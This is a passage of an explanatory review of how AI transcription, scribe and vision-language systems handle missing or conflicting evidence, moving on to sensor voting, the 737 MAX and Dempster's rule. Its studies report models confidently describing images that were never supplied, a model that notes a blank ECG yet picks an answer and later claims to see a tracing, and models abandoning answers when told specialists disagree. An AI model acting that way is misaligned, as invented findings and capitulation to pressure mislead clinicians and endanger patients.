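The first row comes from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), as reported in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The second comes from *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, by Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), and the others are Zolkepli's. The figures presumably differ because the studies used different sounds, decoding settings and definitions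 of text. Zolkepli's figures in the table count only outputs that contain words. When he also counted outputs containing only punctuation, all three rose to 100%.

Newer recognizers do this too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, found that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of noise-only files. The paper used its own test set, so this figure can't be compared directly with those for OpenAI's Whisper. None of these percentages describes ordinary use, because most recordings people transcribe are largely speech.

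Training a model to output nothing when no one is speaking can also make it miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper produced words for 9.3% of Zolkepli's non-speech sounds, but it recovered 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original model. In a clinic, using such a model could result in transcripts with fewer invented sentences but more missing answers.

### Audits of medical note-taking systems

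An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. It usually works in two steps, transcribing the speech and then selecting and rewording what belongs in the record. An error in the note can come from either step, but most audits examine only the note.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed tests of the 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for health-care providers. Each vendor processed the same two simulated consultations, and medical evaluators checked the notes. Twelve systems contradicted the recording by naming a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine added things that nobody had said, such as "no masses found" or an order for blood tests. Omissions were the most common failure, with 17 systems leaving out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the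 two notes and six doing so in both.

These figures count systems, so they don't show what share of notes would be wrong in practice, and they describe old versions. According to JMIR, a medical publisher, doctors objected that the tests date from 2024 and that doctors are supposed to review each note. But the auditor found that the software didn't require doctors to confirm they had done so. The province's scoring gave accuracy only 4% of the marks and set no minimum, so a system could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval.

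Taylor and colleagues studied real consultations in July and August 2024. The 31 doctors used one scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them, usually within hours of the visit. They rated each error by how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

| Error | Notes affected | Share of notes (%) | Notes rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 64 | 18.0 | 7 |
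| Invented something that nobody discussed | 41 | 11.5 | 9 |
| Misreported or misattributed something discussed | 33 | 9.3 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 | 1.1 | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, but doctors rated inventions as potentially serious about twice as often (22% of affected notes, compared with 11% for omissions). The third row contains the clearest contradictions of the recording, such as a note that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Altogether, 19 notes (5.3%) had an error with a high harm rating. The true share could be higher, because the doctors judged the notes from memory and may have forgotten details the scribe left out. The doctors had also volunteered to try the product.

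Other studies measure different things. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences were invented. At that rate, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one invented sentence, if errors were independent. None of these figures shows how many patients were harmed.

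### Lip movements and sound

Some recognizers also use video of the speaker's mouth. One encoder processes the sound and another the lip movements, and the model combines the two, much as people do in the McGurk experiments. The video helps most when noise masks a sound that is visible on the lips. If a rattling trolley makes "five" and "nine" sound alike, the lower lip touching the teeth at the start of "five" can show which was said. Video is less useful for telling apart "p", "b" and "m", which look nearly the same, and doesn't help if the doctor wears a mask.

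Combining speech with lip movements works only if both come from the same person at the same moment. If the camera is on the patient while the doctor speaks, or the video lags, the lip movements don't match the words being heard. A model that always combines them could then get a word wrong that it would have recognized correctly from sound alone. To avoid this, it would first need to estimate whether the voice and lips belong together, as people's judgments suggest they do. Current general models are poor at this, as their results on the AVID benchmark of mismatched sound showed.

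The Ontario and Davis audits have no data on lip-reading, since both tested scribes that received only audio. The nearest medical evidence comes from *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, which tested a scribe that received video as well as audio. In simulated medication histories, the scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, with 10 omissions and 36 false entries. One false entry recorded a strength of 145 mg as 160 mg. The study didn't test lip-reading, so it doesn't show what happens when lips and voice disagree.

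### A spoken correction that loses to the record

Suppose a patient's chart lists three milligrams of a drug, and the doctor says, "Let's go up to five." An AI scribe has the chart as context, but a passing trolley partly drowns out the dose, so the sound favours "five" over "three" by only 3 to 1. In past visits, the chart's dose was right 4 times out of 5, which favours "three" by 4 to 1. If the system multiplies these odds, "three" wins by 4 to 3, and the note reads "Continue three milligrams" without showing that the choice was nearly even.

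The doctor skims the note that evening. It reads well, and checking it against the chart makes the error look more credible because the two match. The pharmacy repeats the old prescription, and the patient stays on a dose the doctor thought was too low. If the doctor had instead been lowering the dose because of side effects, the patient would keep taking too much.

The error also makes the next one more likely. At the following visit, the record contains two entries of three milligrams. Each alone favours "three" by 4 to 1, so a system that treats them as independent evidence favours it by 16 to 1. Even if the doctor now says "five" clearly enough to favour it by 9 to 1, "three" wins by 16 to 9. But the second entry was a copy of the first. If the system counted them as one, "five" would win by 9 to 4.

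Better arithmetic alone wouldn't have prevented the first error, because the 4-to-1 odds came from visits where the dose mostly stayed the same. The words "go up to" show that the doctor was raising the dose at this visit. A system that used those words would have treated three milligrams as ruled out.

Neither the Ontario nor the Davis audit counted how often an old record displaced a spoken correction. The closest field evidence is two errors that Taylor and colleagues list. One note contained the wrong dose in the treatment plan, and another wrongly told the patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. The doctors rated these 4 and 5 out of 5 for possible harm. The study doesn't give the cause of either error, so an old record is only one possible explanation.

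## Medical images and patient records

A patient's record can outweigh an X-ray, just as an old chart entry outweighed what the doctor said in the example of the spoken dose. A model can also answer a question about an X-ray correctly without using the X-ray, because the question and the patient's details often suggest the answer. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do if the image and the record disagreed.

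### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid in the lungs. The researchers kept the question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In a same-label swap, the new X-ray matches the old one on that finding, so the right answer stays the same. In an opposite-label swap, the right answer reverses.

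They start from the questions that a system answered correctly with the original X-ray. The unrelated-image answer rate, UAR, is the percentage of those answers that stay the same after a same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate, OFR, is the percentage that change after an opposite-label swap. The two combine into a single score, the swap specificity premium:

$$\text{SSP} = \text{OFR} - (100 - \text{UAR}).$$

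The part in brackets is the percentage of answers that changed although the right answer hadn't. Subtracting it leaves only the extra changes that occur when the finding itself changes. For Google's Gemma-4-26B, UAR is 77.7 and OFR is 53.6, so the score is 53.6 - 22.3, or about 31. (The paper reports 30.9, because it calculates the score only on cases with a usable answer under both swaps.)

Both rates also measure accuracy on the replacement X-rays, since the correct response is to keep the answer after a same-label swap and change it after an opposite-label swap. Gemma therefore got about 66% of the replacement X-rays right. A system whose answer never depends on the image would get exactly half right and score zero.

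All columns except the last are percentages. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on "yes" cases and "no" cases, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. That column covers only questions that require the X-ray.

| System | Input | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | Image only | 72.2 | 66.0 | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
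| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 68.8 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 58.2 | 57.4 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 65.0 | 61.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 46.6 | 48.9 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 47.9 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question only | 55.3 | 53.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question only | 40.7 | 43.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

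Whenever LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, produced an answer, it was "Yes", whatever the image. Mistral-Small-4 changed 15.0% of its correct answers when a new image showed a different finding and 13.6% when the new image showed the same finding, so the finding itself made little difference. Both results may be specific to the copies tested, because one was a compressed release and the other a converted one, and the researchers didn't compare either with its reference version.

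MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% without receiving any X-rays, which beat both of those systems but was only slightly above the 52.0% that answering "No" to everything would get. On the 452 questions where the finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it said "Yes" to nearly everything. That was higher than any of the three multimodal models that used the image, so a benchmark made only of such cases would have ranked a model that received no images above them.

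The four remaining systems did use the image, but they changed only about half of their correct answers when the finding changed. They may have based the unchanged answers on the question alone, or they may have misinterpreted the new X-rays. The RAD-DINO classifier can't process questions, yet it kept about 40% of its correct answers after an opposite-label swap because it misclassified many of the new X-rays. A low flip rate can therefore result from poor image interpretation, neglect of the image, or both, and only a rate near zero, like LLaVA-Med's, clearly indicates neglect.

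A high flip rate is also ambiguous because the researchers matched the replacement X-rays on one finding, so the new patient could also differ in other diseases, medical devices or the angle of the X-ray. A model might, for example, infer a lung problem from the chest tube used to treat it. Flip rates also varied widely by finding. The four systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but three of them changed less than 6% of their answers about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

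Two radiologists answered 200 of the questions, half with the finding present and half without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists saw sharper images, at 512 by 512 pixels instead of 224 by 224, which may explain some of the gap. The mix of cases affects the comparison even more. On another 80 questions, chosen by difficulty and all with the answer "Yes", three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100%.

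Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three multimodal models that used the image. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the image, since evidence often extends beyond the marked box. The same mask changed only 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of another's.

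The models' confidence did not help tell the cases apart. Gemma's confidence averaged 97.9% for correct answers that depended on the marked region and 99.7% for those that didn't. A doctor who trusted the most confident answers would, if anything, be choosing those that relied less on the visible evidence.

### Taking the image away

Removing the image is a simpler test, and researchers can run it on closed models with ordinary exam questions. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran it in *The Illusion of Readiness*, using two sets of diagnostic questions named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. The table gives percentage accuracy.

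| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 37.7 |

The small losses on JAMA don't necessarily show a fault in the models. A good case description can be enough for a diagnosis, and a doctor might not need the picture either. The scores on the 175 questions are harder to justify, because the text was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and guessing among five options would score 20%.

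GPT-5 seems to use the answer options as clues when the image is missing. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the image fell to 20%. This suggests it had learned which answer tends to go with a familiar set of options, or had seen the published questions in training. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions, mostly because it refused to answer without the image, which is what users should want.

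In a removal test, a model's score without the image reflects its default answer as much as its use of real X-rays. In the X-ray audit, Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The three multimodal models that used the image said "No" whenever they gave an answer, so their accuracy depended only on how many questions had "No" as the right answer. Gemma often gave no answer, and responded 1,562 times that the cat photograph contained no chest.

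Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions that depend closely on what the image shows and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Both models followed the new image far more often than chance, but they failed on about half of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the models, when wrong, kept the old answer or chose a third one.

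### Describing images that nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about images, without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described details of the image more than 60% of the time instead of mentioning that it was missing. With extra instructions of the kind that benchmarks often use, most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time.

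When asked to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro often answered "normal", but it named a disease more often. The researchers asked it 200 times about each of five kinds of image, including a chest X-ray, a brain scan and a photograph of skin. The diseases it named included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, the model might therefore reply with a cancer diagnosis and give no sign that anything went wrong.

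Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On test questions it hadn't seen, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could do this because the wording of the benchmark's questions gives away many of the answers. Those clues wouldn't be available with real patients.

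The researchers propose deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options each, this removed 77% of the items and lowered GPT-5.1's score from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter also deletes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the low score doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 can barely interpret the images. The researchers advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models involved.

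Models sometimes report that an image is missing and answer anyway. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, replaced the images in 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam with white rectangles of the same size. The instructions allowed the model, an unnamed leading proprietary system, to decline if it couldn't interpret the image. Its responses mentioned the blank image on 35 questions, and it still chose an answer on 29 of those.

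One question depended on an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The model correctly reported that the image was white and that it couldn't assess the heartbeat, then chose option C. When the researchers asked whether it was sure, it replied that, looking more carefully, it could now see a tracing with an irregular rhythm, and it switched to B. Two turns later, it said that the image seemed to be empty and that it had perhaps tried to see something that wasn't there, then chose E. Over ten repetitions of the same question, it changed its answer ten times.

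Basing an answer on a real image did little to protect it from being overturned when challenged. When asked "Are you sure?", the model changed 62.5% of its answers based on real images and 51.8% of those based on blank ones. When told that three specialists had agreed on a different answer, it changed 94.4% and 98.1%. Felizzi and colleagues also made that claim to a second model, which changed its answers far less often (34.2% and 36.8% on 38 of the questions), but the image again made little difference. The study is small, and exam questions may encourage a model to pick something. Even so, the ECG exchange shows that a model can point out missing evidence without acting on it, much as models in the film tests made little use of signs that a question was false.

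### Training a model to depend on the image

Developers can also try to train the problem away. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with counterfactual examples. For each training question, they found a very similar image whose correct answer was different. The model then earned the reward

$$r = R + 0.5\,D,$$

where $R$ is 1 if its answer to the real image is right and $D$ is 1 if its answer changes when the similar image takes the real one's place. Otherwise they are 0. A right answer that changes earns 1.5, and a right answer that stays the same earns 1. A wrong answer that changes still earns 0.5, because the formula doesn't check whether the new answer is right.

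The researchers tested the retrained model, called CORAL, on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. In some runs, they cut each image into small squares and shuffled the squares. The table gives percentages.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the real image | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Correct with the shuffled image | 43.8 | 46.8 |
| Correct with no image | 34.5 | 50.8 |
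| Same answer with real and shuffled image | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| Wrong with the real image, right with the shuffled one | 14.0 | 6.0 |

Zafar and colleagues highlight that accuracy rose by 6.7 points and that the measure in the last row, which they call the visual hallucination rate, fell by 8.0 points. They also report, as a point against their method, that the model now gives the same answer to a shuffled image about 70% of the time.

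A question counts towards the hallucination rate only if shuffling changes the answer, so a model that ignored images completely would score zero, the best possible result. The share of answers that changed fell from 48.2% to 30.2%. If the same proportion of changes had been harmful as before, this drop alone would have lowered the hallucination rate to about 8.8%, roughly two thirds of the improvement, without any better use of the image.

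Accuracy without any image rose by about 16 points, more than twice the gain with the image, so these results don't show that CORAL depends more on the images. The training seems mostly to have made the model better at this kind of question, perhaps because three of the four benchmarks also supplied training examples. The method may still help with a different reward, such as one that requires the right answer to both images.

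### A wrong report beside the right image

In the examples so far, the text was incomplete or uninformative. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested contradictions between text and image. They took 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half with one of five abnormalities, along with text from each patient's record. Then they replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient who had the opposite label. The models had to classify the X-ray as normal or abnormal.

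The table shows accuracy in percent. When the text was wrong, the correct answer was the one that matched the X-ray. When the X-ray was wrong, the researchers still scored answers against the original label, which then matched only the text. A high figure in the last column therefore means that the model followed the text.

| Model | Both correct | X-ray only | Text only | Wrong text | Wrong X-ray |
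|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 67 | 83 | 18 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 68 | 83 | 17 | 82 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 50 | 78 | 20 | 78 |

All of these models followed the text almost every time. Medical training didn't prevent this. MedGemma-4B fell from 76% to 28% when the text was wrong. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

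Two features of the experiment favour the text. The labels for these X-rays come from software that reads radiologists' reports, so the answer key is itself derived from text. The paper also describes the supplied text sometimes as the patient's history and sometimes as the radiology report. A history is separate evidence about the patient, while a report is a radiologist's reading of the same image, so relying on the text is easier to justify if it is a report.

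Restrepo and colleagues also gave the models up to five older reports, which they call irrelevant. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only one or two points, but LLaVA fell from 79% to 66% and MedGemma 1.5 from 85% to 71%. Four of the reports were about other parts of the body, such as a knee or a wrist. The fifth was for an earlier chest X-ray with the opposite result, which is relevant because a chest that was normal six months ago is slightly more likely to be normal today.

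Misleading text is more likely than misleading images to steer models toward a particular wrong answer. *MC-CXR* (2026) tested ten models on chest X-rays and found that both kinds of context made models abandon answers they had got right from the image alone. Of the answers that changed after misleading text, 74.6% moved to the label the text suggested, compared with 17.6% for misleading visual context, such as an earlier X-ray from another patient.

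Scans often contain text, such as dates, patient details and the letter that marks left or right. The second-hand account of a radiology study on tianpan.co gives no usable rate for how often text in a scan overrides the image in a model's answer. A direct test would insert the word "normal" into an X-ray image of a fracture. It would then compare the model's answer with its answers to the unmarked X-ray and to the unmarked X-ray with "normal" typed in the prompt. Models shouldn't learn to ignore all text in scans, though, because the side marker may be the only sign of which lung is which.

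### Ignoring an image and weighing it

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* lists reliance on clinical context among the limitations of the seven models it tested, but some reliance on context is good medical practice. Doctors interpret images in light of a patient's history, and a faint shadow on an X-ray means more in someone with a fever and a cough. So a model that follows the record when it contradicts the X-ray isn't necessarily ignoring the X-ray.

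GPT-5's results show how hard it is to tell whether a model is weighing the X-ray against the text or ignoring the X-ray. GPT-5 was right 67% of the time from the X-ray alone, or odds of about 2 to 1, and 83% of the time from the text alone, or about 5 to 1. If the two sources err independently and the model has only these averages to go on, the odds favor the text by 5 to 2 whenever they disagree, so the model should always follow the text. GPT-5 scored 18% when the text was wrong. A model that reasoned this way would score 17%, and so would a model that never looked at the X-ray.

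The difference should appear in individual cases. An X-ray showing a very large pool of fluid should get much better odds than 2 to 1, so a model that weighs its evidence should sometimes follow the image. In the blur experiment on ordinary photographs, Qwen3-VL did follow the image more often when it was sharp. The same test on X-rays would sort them by how obvious the finding is. The instruction to give the image priority failed, which is already evidence against careful weighing, because a model that takes reliability into account should respond when the user says which source to trust.

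A high score on cases where the image and text disagree can also mislead. *CheXFuse* (2026) describes a classifier that combines chest X-rays with report text. On 38 test cases, an image-only version and a text-only version disagreed in all three training runs, and the combined classifier was right on 37 of them. The text-only version was right on the same 37. In the remaining case, the image was right and the combined classifier followed the text. Its answers on all 38 therefore match those of a system that always follows the text. To show that it weighs the two, the test would need more cases in which the image is right.

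Giving GPT-5 the text raises its average accuracy from 67% to 83%, so by that measure the text is clearly worth including. If a share $c$ of patients had text with the opposite label attached by mistake, expected accuracy on those patients would be 18%, and overall accuracy would be roughly $83 - 65c$. It would fall below 67% only if more than about a quarter of the records were wrong in this way, which no hospital would tolerate.

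However, that average doesn't account for why doctors order X-rays. They often order one because the history hasn't settled the question, or to catch what the history misses. A model that repeats the history is accurate for most patients but useless for those whose X-ray would have changed the diagnosis.

A model that follows the patient's record over the image can also make doctors count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient's symptoms favour pneumonia by 4 to 1, and the X-ray, read on its own, counts against it by 3 to 1. Together they favour pneumonia by only 4 to 3. But if the model follows the symptoms and answers "pneumonia", and the doctor takes this as a separate reading of the X-ray that favours pneumonia by 3 to 1, the doctor arrives at 12 to 1. Doctors make the same error when they take a copied chart entry as a second finding. Here, whether the doctor should expect a separate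 reading depends on the question. "What does this X-ray show?" is about the image alone, while "What does this patient have?" calls for all the evidence.

### From test sets to hospitals

None of these studies observed a model in clinical use. They used stored images, exam questions and records that the researchers had deliberately mixed up. The X-ray audit covered only open models and yes-or-no questions, whereas Lotfinia and colleagues note that the main clinical use of such systems is writing reports. Restrepo and colleagues made their models choose between "normal" and "abnormal", so the models couldn't reply that the record seemed to belong to someone else. The studies of GPT-5 and Gemini tested general models with researchers' prompts, whereas a hospital product may add its own checks.

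The risk to patients depends on the product of three rates: how often the text beside an image is wrong in a way that matters, how often the model follows it, and how often the doctor misses the error. The experiments estimate only the second, at around 80% for the models in Restrepo's table. At that rate, if 1% of the text were wrong and doctors missed half of the resulting errors, 10,000 X-rays would produce about 40 uncorrected mistakes. There would be fewer than one if 0.1% were wrong and doctors missed a tenth. Both pairs of figures are invented, and these studies don't show which is more realistic.

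The closest field evidence is the Davis study of medical notes, but its scribe did not work with images. A comparable study in radiology would record the model's reading of the image alone, its reading with the patient's record, and the doctor's final diagnosis. Comparing the two readings would show how often the record changes the model's answer, and checking them against the diagnosis would show whether the change is an improvement.

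## Monitoring and driving with several sensors

A doctor can look at an X-ray again, but a monitoring system or a self-driving car has to act on its sensors continuously, often with nobody comparing their readings. Engineers had rules for handling conflicting sensors long before multimodal models existed. With one sensor, a wrong reading looks the same as a right one. Two sensors that should agree can show that one is wrong, but not which one. With three, the system can discard a single faulty reading because the other two agree.

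*Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), a note from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, lists the usual arrangements for shutting down an industrial process. In a two-out-of-three system, for example, the process stops when at least two of three sensors report danger. The table gives the resulting percentages if the sensors err independently, each with a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of reporting one that isn't there.

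| Process stops when | Real danger missed | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reports danger | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Either of two sensors does | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| Both of two sensors do | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| At least two of three do | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With two sensors, the designer has to choose whether to reduce missed dangers or false stops. A third sensor reduces both. Kenexis says the choice should depend on how the equipment tends to fail and what a needless shutdown costs.

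### When voting fails

The figures in the table hold only if the sensors fail independently. Primatech's *The Importance of Diversity for Redundant Safeguards* warns that extra sensors help much less when one cause can disable several at once. If one failure in ten comes from a cause that affects all three sensors, the two-out-of-three system misses about 0.12% of real dangers, four times the figure in the table.

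An Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, in November 2008 after a failure of this kind. The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers rinsed the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors, and water entered at least two of them and froze in flight. Code7700, citing the official investigation, reports that the two sensors stuck at 4.2° and 3.8°. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that this disabled the aircraft's protection against too high an angle. The crew then lost control during a low-speed test, and all seven people on board died. The frozen sensors differed by only 0.4°, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault, and a majority vote would have rejected a working third sensor.

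Software can create the same problem without any faulty hardware. If two AI detectors analyse the same camera feed, their agreement is not independent confirmation. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) proposes a method for robots working alongside people that separates the strength of each source's evidence from the question of which sources may count as independent support. To answer that question, the method relies on a supplied record of how each piece of evidence was obtained, so its results can be wrong if the record is inaccurate or incomplete.

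Voting also requires sensors that measure the same thing. A camera may show an empty corridor while a microphone picks up shouting around the corner. Both readings are correct, so a vote between them would make no sense.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had enough sensors to detect the fault that led to two crashes. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, covers the first, Lion Air flight 610. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the forward fuselage. A flight-control function called MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. On any given flight, MCAS relied on only one of the sensors. It ran on one of two computers, alternating between flights, and that computer used only the sensor on its own side.

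The day before the crash, an engineer replaced the left sensor with one that was misaligned by about 21°. Boeing had intended to include an "AOA DISAGREE" message as standard, to appear when the two sensors differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds. But the display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Lion Air hadn't, so the message never appeared. Boeing had discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it didn't affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

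The crew did get warnings that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed, and the control column shook continuously to warn of a stall. The bad sensor caused these warnings, but the crew had no indication that it was the cause. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and could do so again five seconds after the pilots countered it with their trim switches.

KNKT found that the missing message made the fault harder for the crew to diagnose and for engineers to repair. The message might not have saved the flight, because the pilots' procedure for it called for no action. The crew of the previous flight, who had the same faulty sensor and no message, took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was happening, then cut power to the tail's electric motor and landed safely. The more serious flaw was that MCAS could act on a single wrong reading. KNKT notes that Boeing had rated an unintended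 activation as "Major" rather than "Hazardous", so the rules didn't require the more rigorous analysis that could have identified this flaw.

In the second crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from the left sensor triggered MCAS four times, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The two crashes killed 346 people. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed a series of failures by Boeing and its regulator rather than a single technical mistake.

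The regulator's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) describes the repair. MCAS now compares the two sensors and does nothing if their readings differ by more than 5.5°. It can activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the disagreement message works on every aircraft. Two sensors are enough for MCAS because pilots can fly without it, so it can safely do nothing when the sensors disagree. A self-driving car can't simply stop using its sensors.

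### Dempster's rule and its conflict term

Comparing two angles is easy because both are numbers on one scale. When sources instead give degrees of support for different explanations, one way to combine them is Dempster's rule, from a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Each source divides a total of 1 among the possible answers. It can also assign some to the whole set of answers, which means that it doesn't know. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two sources' assignments, the combined support for a set of answers $X$ is

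$$m(X) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{Y \cap Z = X} m_1(Y)\,m_2(Z), \qquad K = \sum_{Y \cap Z = \varnothing} m_1(Y)\,m_2(Z).$$

The rule multiplies each part of one source's support by each part of the other's. If the two parts have an answer in common, the product counts towards it. The other products add up to the conflict, $K$. The rule discards these and scales up the remaining products so that they total 1.

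Lotfi Zadeh devised a well-known example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a factory alarm goes off. A camera system assigns a probability of 0.99 to a fire and 0.01 to a wiring fault, while a microphone system assigns 0.99 to a gas leak and 0.01 to a wiring fault.

| | Microphone: gas leak, 0.99 | Microphone: wiring fault, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera: fire, 0.99** | Conflict, 0.9801 | Conflict, 0.0099 |
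| **Camera: wiring fault, 0.01** | Conflict, 0.0099 | Wiring fault, 0.0001 |

The conflict $K$ is 0.9999, so only 0.0001 remains, all of it assigned to the wiring fault. Dividing this by $1-K$ gives 1, so the rule returns a wiring fault with certainty, although both systems rated it very unlikely.

Multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same result if the three causes are equally likely beforehand. The logic is sound if the camera system has really ruled out a gas leak and the microphone system has really ruled out a fire, because only the wiring fault is left. The mistake is to treat two fallible systems as certain about what they exclude. If a tenth of each system's support is moved to "don't know", the rule gives fire and gas leak about 47% each and the wiring fault 1%. That is a much better answer, but the operator also needs to see $K$ to know that the systems contradict each other.

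### Fusion methods that keep the conflict

Some newer methods train neural networks to produce this kind of support. *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2026) compares itself with several of them, including a 2021 method called TMC. For each source, such a network estimates an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $N$ possible answers. The support for an answer, $b_k$, and the remaining uncertainty, $u$, are usually

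$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{N}{S}, \qquad S = N + \sum_k e_k.$$

With three possible answers and 27 units of evidence for a fire, $S$ is 30, so the belief in a fire is 0.9 and the uncertainty is 0.1. TMC then combines the sources using Dempster's rule.

Now suppose a second source is equally sure of a gas leak. Dempster's rule gives each explanation about 0.47 and lowers the uncertainty from 0.1 for each source alone to 0.05 for the two combined, even though the sources contradict each other. *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) criticises existing methods for assuming that adding more confident opinions always reduces uncertainty, and proposes a way of combining sources that takes conflict into account.

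*EvidentialRAG* (2026) applies a different rule to conflicting documents retrieved by a search. It can move some or all of the conflict into "don't know" instead of discarding it, and it keeps the average $K$ as a separate warning. If all of the conflict is moved, the fire and the gas leak in the example get 0.09 each, and "don't know" gets 0.82.

When there are more than two sources, this rule combines them in pairs, and the order can change the result. Suppose a third source supports the fire as strongly as the first. If the two sources that agree come first, the fire ends up with 0.10. If the source that supports the gas leak comes second, the fire ends up with 0.83. Dempster's rule gives 0.91 in any order. *Structure-Aware Prototype Guided Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2025) describes methods based on Dempster's rule as sensitive to order, but the rule itself isn't, so any such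 effect must come from changes to the rule or from another part of those methods.

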